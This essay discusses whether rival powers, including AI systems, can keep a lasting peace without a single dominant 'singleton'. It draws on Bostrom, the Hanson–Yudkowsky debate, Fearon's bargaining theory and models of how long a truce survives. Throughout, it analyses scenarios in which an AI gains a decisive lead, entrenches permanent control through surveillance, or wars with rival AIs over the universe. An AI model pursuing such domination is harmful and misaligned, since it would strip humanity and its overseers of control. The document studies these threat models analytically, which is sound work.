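# Lasting peace between rival powers when none can overpower the others

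## What is the dispute about?

The dispute is about whether several rival powers, none of which can defeat the rest, can stay at peace permanently with nobody ruling over them, or whether their peace lasts only until they go to war or one of them dominates the others. The powers may be states, AI systems, or groups of people who control AI systems. Theorists of international relations study this question, and people writing about advanced artificial intelligence have also discussed it since the early 2000s.

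The nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union is the familiar case. Neither government could be certain of destroying the other's whole arsenal in a first strike, and the surviving weapons would have been enough to devastate the attacker. Each therefore had a strong reason not to attack. This is called deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making sure the attacker would suffer an unacceptable loss.

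A multipolar world has several top-level powers, none of which controls the others. It is in stalemate when each power either cannot defeat the others or would suffer losses it finds unacceptable in doing so. In a truce, the rivals refrain from attacking each other but keep their own power and aims. They don't need to be friends or share a purpose. But if no higher authority can punish a breach, the truce has to be a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps out of its own interest.

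### Bostrom's singleton

The alternative to a multipolar world is usually called a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, but many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

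Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so strong that no other entity could thwart its plans. Less obviously, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as an agency in his broad sense, and so as a singleton.

Bostrom explained how a moral code could do the same. The code might tell its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders do better by joining. The code may then spread to everyone without a conqueror or a government. Bostrom added that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, so a universal rule about politeness would presumably not qualify.

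So a singleton need not look like a ruler. It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might work almost unnoticed, guaranteeing security and little else. For Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, including the arms race, which he noted is costly even when no war follows. The drawback is that everything depends on the one singleton. When a state stagnates today, its people can emigrate, better ideas can filter in from abroad, and more successful states can overtake it. A bad singleton would have no outside world from which such help could come.

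This definition is broad enough to cause confusion in arguments about peace. Someone who says that lasting peace requires a singleton may mean that it requires a world dictator, or only a rule that everybody has reason to follow. In a 2008 comment thread about singletons, one participant pointed out that Bostrom's examples included a shared moral code with provisions for its own defence. Another replied that if the word covered that much, the world was already in a singleton and nobody would mind keeping it.

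### Why AI revived the question

No state has ever ruled the whole planet, and for most of history the prospect was remote enough to ignore. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He cited the long movement from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also argued that an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence could stop others from catching up, and that with good enough surveillance its position might be permanent. He acknowledged that some technologies, such as cryptography, make strong central control harder.

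Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) traces the urgency of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals, to the belief that one powerful and coherent agent, a singleton, may end up imposing its goals on the world. Beren's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that under a singleton, any property right would survive only at the singleton's whim. People who expect capital and markets to carry on are therefore assuming that many independent AI systems will trade peacefully under human governments and law. It is much less clear how such a world would behave. Beren's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), which asks what a world of perhaps trillions of AIs would look like, describes the many-AI case as still fairly underexplored.

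### The debate of 2008

The best-known argument about the two futures was between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. A later collection includes their main essays, along with contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

On the surface, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about a forecast. Yudkowsky expected that an AI that reached a certain level would become able to improve itself, with each improvement leading to the next, until it came near the limits of its hardware. He thought his argument would hold even if this took two years, because it depended on one project gaining abilities that nobody else could match. Hanson expected the change to come through emulations, human minds copied into computers, and doubted that any one group would gain a dominant position that way.

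The dispute over the forecast reflected a deeper disagreement about what to fear. Hanson feared what people do when they believe a contest can have only one winner. In a total war, as he described it, each side believes the other is bent on complete victory, considers surrender unacceptable and treats every interaction as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Each side then refuses all cooperation and puts everything into growth and fighting. To him, telling the world that you are building an AI and plan for it to take over sounded like declaring total war on everyone else. The builders' good intentions did not help, because many people would see an attempt to place them under even a benevolent machine as an act of war.

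Yudkowsky thought this unfair. He had used the term "winner-take-all technology" to mean one that tends to leave some local entity with the *option* of becoming a singleton. He argued that whether technology has that property is a question of fact, and that the answer implies nothing about whether or how anyone should use the option. He had talked about large local jumps in capability, and Hanson had made the leap from those to war. He also did not regard his dealings with the rest of humanity as zero-sum.

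Hanson answered that the label hardly mattered. A man who steps on an ant would not call it total war, though the ant might. But if the man shows that he means to squash the ant, and has badly underestimated how it can retaliate, he will be badly hurt. Likewise, if new AIs cannot easily take over the world, projects that announce a plan to do so could provoke harmful conflict for nothing. This seems to be Hanson's strongest point in the exchange, because it holds whether or not anyone could take over. Even in a true stalemate, fear can drive rivals to war if one of them appears to be trying to break it.

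Yudkowsky thought the abhorrent future was the one *without* a singleton. He pictured many entities, each with full control over the matter around it and physically able to attack any other. Even if they never fought, they would have to devote an enormous share of their resources to defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they would also race to seize anything unclaimed in space, a danger Hanson himself had modelled years before. Most of a future that could have held happy and safe lives would go to seizing resources, guarding them, and sending out seeds to seize more.

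People also disagreed about how far such a world can be called peaceful. One commenter remarked that a tropical rainforest, despite its competition, looks quite peaceful to somebody walking through it. The reply was that bark is armour against insects and a trunk exists to lift a tree above its competitors for sunlight, so only a rock in the forest is not at war. Both descriptions are accurate, because a world can be free of open attack even when nearly everything in it is shaped for conflict.

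Yudkowsky also wanted some global authority because no future can succeed in prohibiting slavery without a way to stop agents from doing certain things with their own computers. He asked his readers to imagine a sadist who owns a star-powered machine full of captive minds and can defend it against all rescuers. One commenter proposed a remedy that needed no global authority, in which a hundred concerned neighbours aim star-powered lasers at the sadist and threaten him into giving in. Another objected that punishing him would use up some of the neighbours' resources, and that beings shaped by hard competition would not make that sacrifice to protect the helpless. The first replied that the neighbours could make up the loss by seizing some of the offender's resources. That may be so, but the prospect of seizing resources gives them a motive to punish that has little to do with whether anyone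 is guilty.

Other participants distrusted absolute power. One preferred contending powers, despite the many casualties, to any singleton he could think of, because he thought a tyrant would eventually take control of it, leaving no hope that freedom would return. Another used the complaint about war against Hanson, asking whether an endless struggle among superintelligent agents would kill more people in total than a short one that somebody won.

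Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer than their heated exchange suggests. Hanson agreed that it was not obvious that people would reject a singleton if they could choose its kind. He worried about the war that might be needed to create one, and said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he shared its assumptions. Yudkowsky had asked Hanson to prepare a line of retreat, a plan in case his forecast turned out to be wrong, and offered one of his own. If minds could not improve themselves fast enough to take over, he would try to have uploaded human minds set up a shared constitution in the form of an operating system. A majority vote would control its highest level of access, and the system would keep their descendants from having to join the race for resources. He said a satisfactory future needed, "if not a singleton, the existence of certain stable global properties".

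That fallback is an early example of a joint enforcer, an institution or AI system that rivals build together to enforce their agreement on all of them. It involves no conquest, which addresses part of Hanson's worry. It would probably also count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, since one of his examples is a world republic.

### Law in place of a ruler

Hanson (2009) set out his own picture of peace among unlike powers in *Prefer Law to Values*. He was responding to a workshop where about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must above all have the right values. He thought they had missed something, and asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He expected them to look for a place that had use for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept predation in check, so that they need not fear for their lives or property. Few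 would consult a survey of national values.

Hanson applied the same test to machines. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, he argued, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, under a law that both sides accept and that settles disputes well enough to keep either from turning to predation or revolution. What robots want does not matter much if they get it mainly by trade. Later, when machines are far ahead, humans will be like retirees choosing a country, with few skills to offer and dependent on respect for their property. He hoped the machines would use the same law among themselves as they used with humans, because breaking it against humans would then put at risk an order on which the machines also rely.

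The proposal shows how a world could hold many powers with different aims and still be orderly, but Hanson did not say what would enforce the law among powers that answer to no one. Inside a country, courts and police enforce the law, and people choosing a country to live in take both for granted. One reader of the essay made a related objection, that a law of this kind must include effective ways to prevent centralised power, or the strongest party will end up controlling the law as well.

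### The claim and the reply

In its sharpest form, the dispute is over a claim attributed to Roko Mijic that a future cannot be peaceful, competitive and without a single ruler all at once. The reply is that rivals who cannot take everything may find trade or a permanent truce to be their next-best option, though such a peace could still destroy what humans value. The original text of this exchange has not been found, so both positions are paraphrased here.

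Mijic, who writes as Roko, took part in the discussions around Hanson's views. In 2008, Hanson addressed one of his remarks about total war to Roko. In another thread on Overcoming Bias, Roko pressed Hanson to say whether he would accept a competitive future of uploaded minds that had no friendship and no morals. Hanson declined to answer until he better understood the scenario. Roko's interest in Hanson's views lasted, and *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list of coverage on George Mason University's website, includes his essay from April 2023, *The Optimistic Hansonian Singularity*.

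The same discussions contain arguments that point toward the claim, though Mijic may not have made them. One commenter suggested that economists trust competition because they have only seen it among humans. Business owners have families, friends and reputations, and states have leaders and publics with ordinary feelings, all of which temper the desire to dominate. Agents that can rewrite themselves might have none of these, in which case experience with markets would be a poor guide to how they compete. A second argument was that competition can turn into a singleton, through one side's victory or voluntary mergers, but a singleton by definition does not turn back into competition, so a long enough future should end with one. A commenter in another thread made a point that could answer this. Life on Earth has been competing for 3.7 billion years, and whenever one kind of organism has gained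 a large advantage, its descendants have diverged and begun competing with each other.

The reply appeals to the rivals' own interests. Even if each would like to have everything, none can get it in a stalemate without unacceptable losses, so each has to choose among the remaining outcomes. War between equals destroys much of what they are fighting over, while a truce lets each keep what it holds and trade lets each add to it. On this view, peace depends on the stalemate lasting and on every rival continuing to believe that it will. It does not require the rivals to change what they want, and it may not require a ruler over them.

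The reply comes with a warning about value erosion, the loss of aims that do not help in competition, either because rivals outcompete those who hold them or because the holders give them up. A truce that forbids attack still allows each power to work harder, copy faster or spend less on anything that brings no advantage. Two powers could keep such a truce forever and still gradually give up what they first wanted to protect as each tries to keep up with the other.

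## Is a peaceful, competitive world without a ruler a contradiction?

The claim attributed to Mijic sounds like a point of logic, but it depends on assumptions about how competitors behave. A strong version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competitors seek advantage. Each would seize what the others hold if it could do so at a cost it found acceptable.
2. Opportunities to do this will arise sooner or later, so peace can last only if something stops the competitors from taking them.
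3. Anything that can stop all of the competitors, and go on stopping them, is a singleton.
4. So no world can be competitive, lastingly peaceful and without a singleton.

The premise about advantage does not require the competitors to be greedy or cruel. In an online discussion of AI systems, one participant reasoned that an AI built to make the universe a certain way will try to stop any agent that interferes, and that the most dangerous are other AIs with different goals. The participant argued that an AI that let others rise would have to fight constantly to survive and would eventually lose. When questioned, the participant granted that this held only if all else was equal. An AI might value the existence of other minds, or find that becoming a singleton was not worth what it would take.

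In a stalemate, a rival would lose more than it gained by trying to become a singleton, so even rivals that want total control may have no reason to attack now. The argument that a peaceful, competitive world without a ruler is a contradiction therefore relies heavily on the claim that one of them will eventually have an opportunity to take over.

People who call a peaceful, competitive world without a ruler a contradiction may mean different things. Some may mean that the description contradicts itself, as "married bachelor" does. Others may mean that such a world could exist for a while but could not last. Still others may mean that it could last but would not be peaceful in any sense worth having. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the other two.

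### Is it a contradiction in terms?

If a peaceful, competitive world without a ruler were a contradiction, the meanings of the words would be enough to rule it out, and nobody would need to study weapons or treaties. The meaning of "singleton" would matter most, because the argument classes whatever keeps the peace as a singleton.

Someone could easily stretch Bostrom's broad sense of "singleton", which includes a moral code that everyone has reason to follow, to cover any arrangement that reliably keeps rivals from attacking each other. Lasting peace would then require a singleton by definition, but we would learn very little from that claim. This is the reason for the objection in the 2008 thread that, on so broad a definition, we already live in a singleton. People who hope for peace among independent powers can go on hoping for it even if others call that peace a singleton.

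The objection goes slightly too far, because Bostrom required coordinated behaviour across world society, which today's states plainly lack. They fight wars and run arms races that most of them would prefer to avoid. But the same requirement also excludes a simple truce between two powers that could each ruin the other. Each refrains from attacking because it would lose more than it could gain. Nobody taxes them both or decides where the border between them runs, and no agency pursues a goal on behalf of the pair.

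A self-enforcing agreement is a third possibility besides war and a ruler. The argument overlooks it by confusing the claim that every competitor has something that stops it with the claim that a single thing stops every competitor. Everybody has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is everybody's mother. In a truce between two powers, each stops the other. A defender could answer that the pattern of mutual threats is a single thing that stops them both. That is true in a sense, but a pattern of threats is not a decision-making agency, and it has no aims or power to defend its own supremacy.

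Economists have built consistent models of order without a ruler. Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He called it a spontaneous order, as opposed to chaos. Each contestant in his model divides its effort between using what it has productively and fighting to gain or defend resources. The order can sustain itself provided that incomes stay above the minimum a contestant needs to survive and extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns.

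A common model of those returns sets the ratio of the two sides' shares equal to the ratio of their fighting efforts raised to a power *m*, which measures how decisive fighting is. If one side puts in twice the effort of the other and *m* is 0.5, it gets about 59% of the resources, and its weaker rival can carry on. If *m* is 4, it gets about 94% and can use its winnings to fight harder.

So a competitive world without a ruler is not a contradiction, but Hirshleifer also found that anarchy is fragile. It is liable to dissolve either into a formless condition he called amorphy or into a more organised system such as a hierarchy. The contestants in his model also never stop devoting resources to conflict, so it is debatable whether their order counts as peace.

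### Does competition always end in a singleton?

A more modest claim is that such a world could exist for a time but would not last. The main argument for it is that competition can turn into a singleton but not the reverse. Mathematicians call a state that can be entered but never left an absorbing state. If there is always some chance of entering that state, a process that runs for long enough will end up there.

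The commenter who put the argument to Hanson also argued that rivals could not count on scattering through space until no single power could reach them all. The commenter held that the usable order in a body of matter grows with the square of its mass. If so, most competitors would have to stay together in the centre, and nobody could ever completely rule out a singleton emerging there.

In international relations, the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that the system of states is moving towards a stable end-state, a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition drives this process, and the logic of anarchy channels that struggle towards a world state, which could therefore form without conquest. Shannon (2005) objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist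 Project* that, apart from death, very little is beyond the power of human free will and social construction.

International realists explain world politics by the struggle of states for power and security. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* explains, they doubt that a world government will ever form, partly because the logic of anarchy makes every state guard its sovereignty jealously. Wendt also appeals to anarchy but expects it to end in a world state, so anarchy alone evidently does not settle whether one will form. The realists' view does not promise peace, though, since states that never accept a common government may go on fighting each other.

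The one-way argument also requires that the chance of competition ending does not shrink toward zero over time, and that a singleton, once formed, never breaks up.

### How long could a truce last?

Whether a small risk eventually becomes a certainty depends on how it changes. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a truce ends in the first period, *p*₂ the chance that it ends in the second period if it has survived the first, and so on. The chance that it outlasts *n* periods is

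(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If the risk of the truce breaking down stays at 1% per period, its chance of surviving *n* periods is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37% for 100 periods and less than 1% for 500, and it falls towards zero as the number of periods grows. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each period, the truce has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever.

A risk that halves each period never reaches zero, but risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to only 2%, however long the series continues. As long as no single period brings certain failure, a truce has some chance of lasting for ever exactly when its risks add up to a finite sum. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) reports that advocates of nuclear abolition sometimes expect the odds to turn against us sooner or later because the risk never reaches zero, but that alone doesn't make failure certain.

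The Strategist also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year, and people reduce it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the probability that one ever happens is 5%.

A risk can also keep falling and still lead to certain failure. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) found that if the annual probability of war falls by a constant factor, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. If there is no reduction, or if the reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability is 1. Suppose that rivals start with a 1% risk and cut it by 50%, then by 25%, then by 12.5%, and so on. The risk falls every time but levels off at about 0.29% per period, so war is still certain eventually. The table compares these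 cases, all with the same starting risk.

| What happens to the risk | Chance of surviving 100 periods | Chance of surviving 500 periods | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| It falls by 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, and so on | 74% | 23% | 0% |
| It falls by 20% each period | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| It halves each period | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In *Nuclear War*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman compared living with a constant risk of nuclear war to playing Russian roulette every day. A man using a gun with 600 chambers can expect to live a hundred times as long as one using a gun with six, but the game will still eventually kill him. Hellman thought that cutting nuclear arsenals in half would similarly delay a nuclear war without preventing it. He proposed dealing with each source of risk in turn, including false alarms and the small wars that draw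 in great powers, and traced all of these sources to a mentality of war.

Hellman wrote that the risks, taken together over a century, made nuclear war virtually inevitable. Elsewhere he put the probability of a full-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, within a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. At those rates, the chance of war over a hundred years is about 63%, within a range of 26% to 95%. These odds are alarming, but only those near the top of the range make war close to inevitable.

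Even if a truce is mathematically certain to fail eventually, the failure may be too far off to matter. A truce with a constant one-in-a-million risk of failing each year has about a 90% chance of lasting 100,000 years. People choosing between that truce and a war would reasonably treat it as permanent, although someone planning for billions of years would not.

### What could make the risk fall?

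The constant 1% risk is an assumption that may be wrong. The comparison with coin tosses or revolvers treats each period as independent of the last. The Strategist argues that human interactions are more like loaded dice, because one throw can change the odds on the next. On this account, nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The formula above can account for this, since it allows the risk to differ between periods. But the example shows only that a crisis can make rivals more cautious, and a crisis can also leave them more suspicious and better armed.

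For a truce to last, the risk of war has to keep falling. Rivals might remove the causes of accidental war one by one, as Hellman recommended. They might also monitor each other better, so that fewer false alarms reach the people who decide on war. Small agreements might lead to larger ones. A writer on deals between AI systems expects this to happen quickly, arguing that once an acceptable settlement exists, every party would rather rule out force permanently than leave the balance open to a later challenge. A critic replied that as the stakes rise, a power that could not bear the possibility of losing might attack before any deal was ready.

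New technology could seriously hinder a steady fall in risk. Suppose that the risk halves each period as before, but that a new weapon occasionally puts it back to 1%. Each shock adds roughly another 2% to the total risk. After about 35 shocks, the truce would have less than an even chance of surviving, and if the shocks continued for ever, its chance would fall to zero. For the truce to last, the shocks must therefore become rarer or milder over time. That could happen if technology matured and left few surprises to discover, or if defence improved so much that a new weapon no longer threatened to be decisive, but nobody knows whether either will happen.

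The calculation also covers only when a truce ends, and a truce can end without producing a singleton. The rivals might fight for a while and settle into a new balance, or they might destroy each other and leave nobody to rule. The risk of war is all someone needs to argue that peace among rivals cannot last. Arguing that competition must end in a singleton requires showing that a war or a merger will eventually leave a single power in charge.

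### Do singletons last?

The one-way argument also assumes that a singleton never ends. The commenter took this to be true by definition, but Bostrom's definition requires only that a singleton be *able* to prevent threats to its supremacy, and it could later lose that ability. Bostrom said only that a singleton might be permanent if security technology became good enough.

If singletons can break up, the world may move back and forth between competition and rule by a singleton. Suppose that in each period competition has a 1% chance of giving way to a singleton, and a singleton has a 0.1% chance of collapsing back into competition. Over a very long time, the world would spend about 91% of its periods under a singleton and 9% in competition, though no particular singleton would be permanent. If the two chances were equal, the world would spend half its time in each condition.

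One reason to expect singletons to break up is internal division. One commenter was 90% confident that no singleton AI would dominate the reachable future, because of the distances involved. Nothing travels faster than light, so an AI spread through space needs local parts that can act without waiting for orders. Even at the nearest star, sending an order and getting a report back would take more than eight years. The AI could keep strict control of its distant parts, but they would then be worse at their tasks, just as military units that must wait for orders generally fight less well than those that can make decisions in the field. If it gave them more freedom, some might act against its aims. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your goals.

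Others in the discussion doubted that an AI would have this problem. Ant colonies mostly avoid it, and one participant blamed the human version on the selfishness that evolution bred into individuals. The commenter answered that worker bees have been found to favour their closest relatives when choosing which larvae to raise as queens, and that animal bodies develop cancer. The cancer example is debatable, because evolution needs some copying errors to produce new forms, whereas an engineer could design a system that copies its instructions almost perfectly.

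Parts that are copied perfectly never change, so they cannot adapt to unforeseen conditions. In the most secure design proposed, each distant part would keep its instructions in memory that nothing could rewrite, wipe all its other memory at intervals, and destroy itself at any sign of a fault. Such a singleton would learn slowly. But inefficiency is dangerous mainly to those with competitors, and a singleton with no outside rivals could accept a great deal of it to protect its position. The case for internal division therefore seems weaker than the commenter's 90% implies, at least for a singleton that starts out alone and is willing to give up some of its abilities.

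A singleton might also decline over a longer period. Another writer compared singletons to past great powers such as Rome and the British Empire, each of which effectively controlled its own smaller world for a time. The British Empire was highly inventive at its height, then stagnated and broke up, and its former parts began competing again. On this view, a singleton that stops improving will end the same way. But these empires all had rivals beyond their borders, and their rulers died and had to be replaced. An AI singleton might have neither weakness, so the empires' collapse is limited evidence that it would collapse too.

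In the 2008 debate, one participant pointed out that a singleton can dissolve itself, but nobody can recall a wave of competing colonists spreading through space. This nearly reverses the one-way argument, because if rivals scatter too far for any power to catch them all, competition becomes the condition that nobody can leave. The participant offered this as a reason for people who are unsure about morality to prefer a singleton, since it would keep more choices open. That reason applies only if the singleton would be willing to give up power.

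### Would it be a peace worth having?

Even if the rivals keep the risk of war falling and none of them ever rules the rest, someone who shares Mijic's suspicion could object that the result is peaceful in name only. Each power might have to spend so much on deterrence that little remained for anything else, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about a world without a singleton. Competition within the truce might also cause value erosion. A 98% chance that the peace lasts for ever doesn't answer this objection, which is about what a long peace does to the powers that keep it.

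## Why would rivals with opposed goals prefer a deal to a fight?

A truce can last only while each rival prefers it to war, and rivals with opposed goals may seem to have nothing to agree about. One writer on AI risk argued this by imagining two machines, one built only to make paperclips and the other only to make pencils. Each would aim to turn the whole universe into its own product. The writer concluded that the two could never settle their differences, so one would eventually have to destroy the other. By the same reasoning, a maker of plastic paperclips would have to fight a maker of metal ones, and even two versions of one program would be mortal enemies if an update changed the goal from blue paperclips to red.

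Opposed goals alone do not mean that rivals will fight. Two machines may disagree about who should have the universe, but neither gains if a war destroys the matter and energy that both need. In one discussion of this problem, someone suggested that a machine that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue paperclips could agree to fill the universe with, say, 70% red and 30% blue, in line with their relative power. People in these discussions call such an agreement a values handshake. The same person suggested that both machines might make purple paperclips instead, but that works only if each values purple somewhat, while dividing the resources works even if each thinks the other's paperclips are worthless.

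### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why wars keep happening despite the losses they bring. Whatever division a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid those losses. This is true even when the winner gains from the war, since it could have had the same gains without fighting. Fearon showed that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always a settlement that both states would prefer to war, although many scholars had assumed that two states could be too far apart for one to exist.

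He was also dissatisfied with the usual appeal to anarchy. Anarchy leaves states free to use force, but that doesn't explain why they fight instead of negotiating if even the winner suffers losses.

Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1, such as a territory or all the matter within reach. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and otherwise B wins it. Whoever wins, the fighting does harm worth *a* to A and *b* to B, on the same scale as the prize. On average, war is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

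A deal gives A a share *x* and leaves B with 1 − *x*. A prefers the deal to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means that *x* must be less than *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer the deal whenever

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that every side prefers to fighting. Its width is *a* + *b*, the combined losses from war. If the rivals are evenly matched and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, and both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

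Suppose the paperclip and pencil machines are equally strong, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of the universe's resources. Fighting gives each machine an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, or 40% on average. A deal to split the universe evenly gives each machine 50% for certain, so both can expect to make more of what they want without liking each other or giving up their goals.

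The deal doesn't have to be fair, either. If A has an 80% chance of winning and the costs are the same, A's share must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. If A's chance is 95%, the upper end of the range passes 1, so B would rather surrender everything than fight. Rivals in a stalemate can expect better terms because none of them is this weak.

Fearon measured the costs of war relative to what each side stands to gain, so the same damage matters less when the prize is larger. If a war between equals would destroy only a thousandth of the universe, both sides prefer a deal to war only when each gets between 0.4995 and 0.5005 of it. The rivals would have to judge their relative strength very precisely to find such a deal, and even a slight disagreement about who would win could keep them from agreeing. If war would destroy nine-tenths of the universe, the range widens to between 0.05 and 0.95, so both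 sides prefer almost any division to fighting. Devastating weapons therefore make it much easier to find a deal that both sides prefer to war, though they also leave more deals to haggle over.

The example of the two machines includes scores for a game between them. If both wait and build up their strength, each scores 50. If both attack, each scores 20. If only one attacks, it scores 51 and its victim scores 10. Both machines would therefore rather wait than fight a war, but each can raise its score from 50 to 51 by striking first. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. A commitment problem can certainly cause a war, but it needs a different remedy from a conflict in which there is no deal that both sides prefer to war.

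### Prizes that cannot be split

Fearon's result requires a prize that can be divided finely enough. If one side must get the whole prize, A's share is either 0 or 1, and neither is between 0.4 and 0.6. The usual example is a disputed throne, since only one prince can be king of Spain.

Fearon thought that few prizes are really indivisible. The side that gives way can receive a concession on another issue or money, which can be divided into any amount. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, but the war came anyway. Slantchev's lecture notes, *The Causes of War* (2005), list shared control as another option. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Fearon noted that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate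 construction contracts among families.

These solutions are often unavailable in practice. The immediate cause of the Franco-Prussian War was a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne. Presumably nobody suggested that the two candidates reign in alternate years, which would have violated too many conventions for any country to make it work. Nationalism has also made it harder for modern leaders to trade territory than it was for princes in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Fearon concluded that the obstacle is usually domestic politics or something similar, and seldom the prize itself.

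AI systems might have less trouble here, since matter, energy and computing time are easy to divide and a machine need not answer to voters. But they could not divide supremacy, because only one rival can be the singleton. They could take turns only if the one in power were willing to step down. A side-payment would help if at least one of them wanted something else enough to give up the chance to rule.

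### Goals that require the rival's destruction

If the paperclip machine wants to destroy the pencil machine only because it fears an attack, a truce it could trust would work just as well. The case is harder if it objects to pencils themselves. Suppose each machine gains 1 for each unit of resources that becomes its own product and loses *h* for each unit that becomes the other's. As before, the machines are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of everything.

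An even split is then worth 0.5 − 0.5*h* to each machine, and war is worth 0.4 − 0.4*h* on average. If *h* is 0.5, the split is worth 0.25 and war 0.2, so a deal is still better, but the range of splits that both prefer to war narrows from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53. At *h* = 1, the even split and war are both worth nothing, and the range disappears. Above that, both machines prefer war, because each would give up some of its own product to see the other's destroyed.

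When two equally matched rivals with opposed goals feel the same way about each other, some deal is better for both than fighting unless each minds the other's gains at least as much as it values its own. A contest isn't zero-sum just because each rival wants the whole universe for itself. For example, a machine that wants only paperclips objects to a rival's pencils only because they use up material.

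Some goals would still rule out any deal. A machine whose sole aim was a universe without pencils would reject any division that left its rival with a factory, but would accept a war that destroyed them both. It has nothing it wants to keep, so a stalemate that depends on the threat of unacceptable losses would not hold, and its rivals would have to be able to stop it physically. Fearon's argument has a similar exception for states that enjoy fighting. If A got 0.15 from the fight itself after costs, it would demand more than 0.65 of the prize, while B would still concede at most 0.6.

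People seem unlikely to give an AI such goals on purpose, but a military AI trained to defeat one particular enemy might come close.

### Rivals who would rather gamble

Fearon also assumed that neither side is risk-seeking. A risk-neutral agent values half the prize as much as an even chance of the whole, and a risk-averse agent prefers the certain half. But some agents might prefer the gamble. For example, an AI might have a vast project that is nearly useless until the AI controls most of the universe. It would value half the universe at far less than half the value of the whole.

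If each side values a share of the prize at the square of its size, half the prize is worth only 0.25. A war between equals that destroys a fifth of the prize gives each side an even chance of winning the remaining 0.8, which it values at 0.64. War is therefore worth 0.32 to each side, more than the even split. An uneven split doesn't help, because each side would need more than about 57% of the prize to prefer it to war. The table compares these agents with others in the same position.

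| Value of a share | Even split | War | Fair lottery for the whole prize | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its square root (risk-averse) | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| The share itself (risk-neutral) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Its square (prefers gambles) | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 | None |

A fair lottery for the whole prize beats war in every row because it offers the same chance of winning and the winner gets the prize intact. So even committed gamblers have a deal that both prefer to fighting, provided that something makes the loser accept the result. This condition matters because once the draw is over, the loser has nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.32 to it, so a loser that has kept its weapons will use them.

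The rivals might let the loser keep part of the prize. If that share were at most about 23%, both sides would still prefer the lottery to war beforehand. But 23% is worth only about 0.05 to an agent of this kind, so the loser would still rather fight. The rivals could also hold many small lotteries, so that no single loss was large enough to fight over. But a hundred draws for a hundredth of the prize each would leave each side with roughly half, which neither wanted. With more than three equal draws, the whole series is worth less to them than war.

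One participant in an online discussion suggested that two AIs could fight over 1% of the universe and agree that the winner would take the rest. If war destroys a fifth of whatever the two sides fight over, the fight would waste only 0.2% of the universe. It would also show which side is stronger, which a lottery would not. But the loser would still have to hand over nearly everything else, and the two sides would still need a way to hold it to the agreement.

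Fearon doubted that many leaders have been this fond of risk, though he named Hitler as a possible exception. He compared such a leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting until he loses his state and his regime. Much the same should apply to AIs. An AI that staked its existence on ten even bets would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving, so few of the powers in a long-lasting stalemate would be habitual gamblers. A newly built AI could still be one, because it would have made few such bets so far.

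### What trade adds

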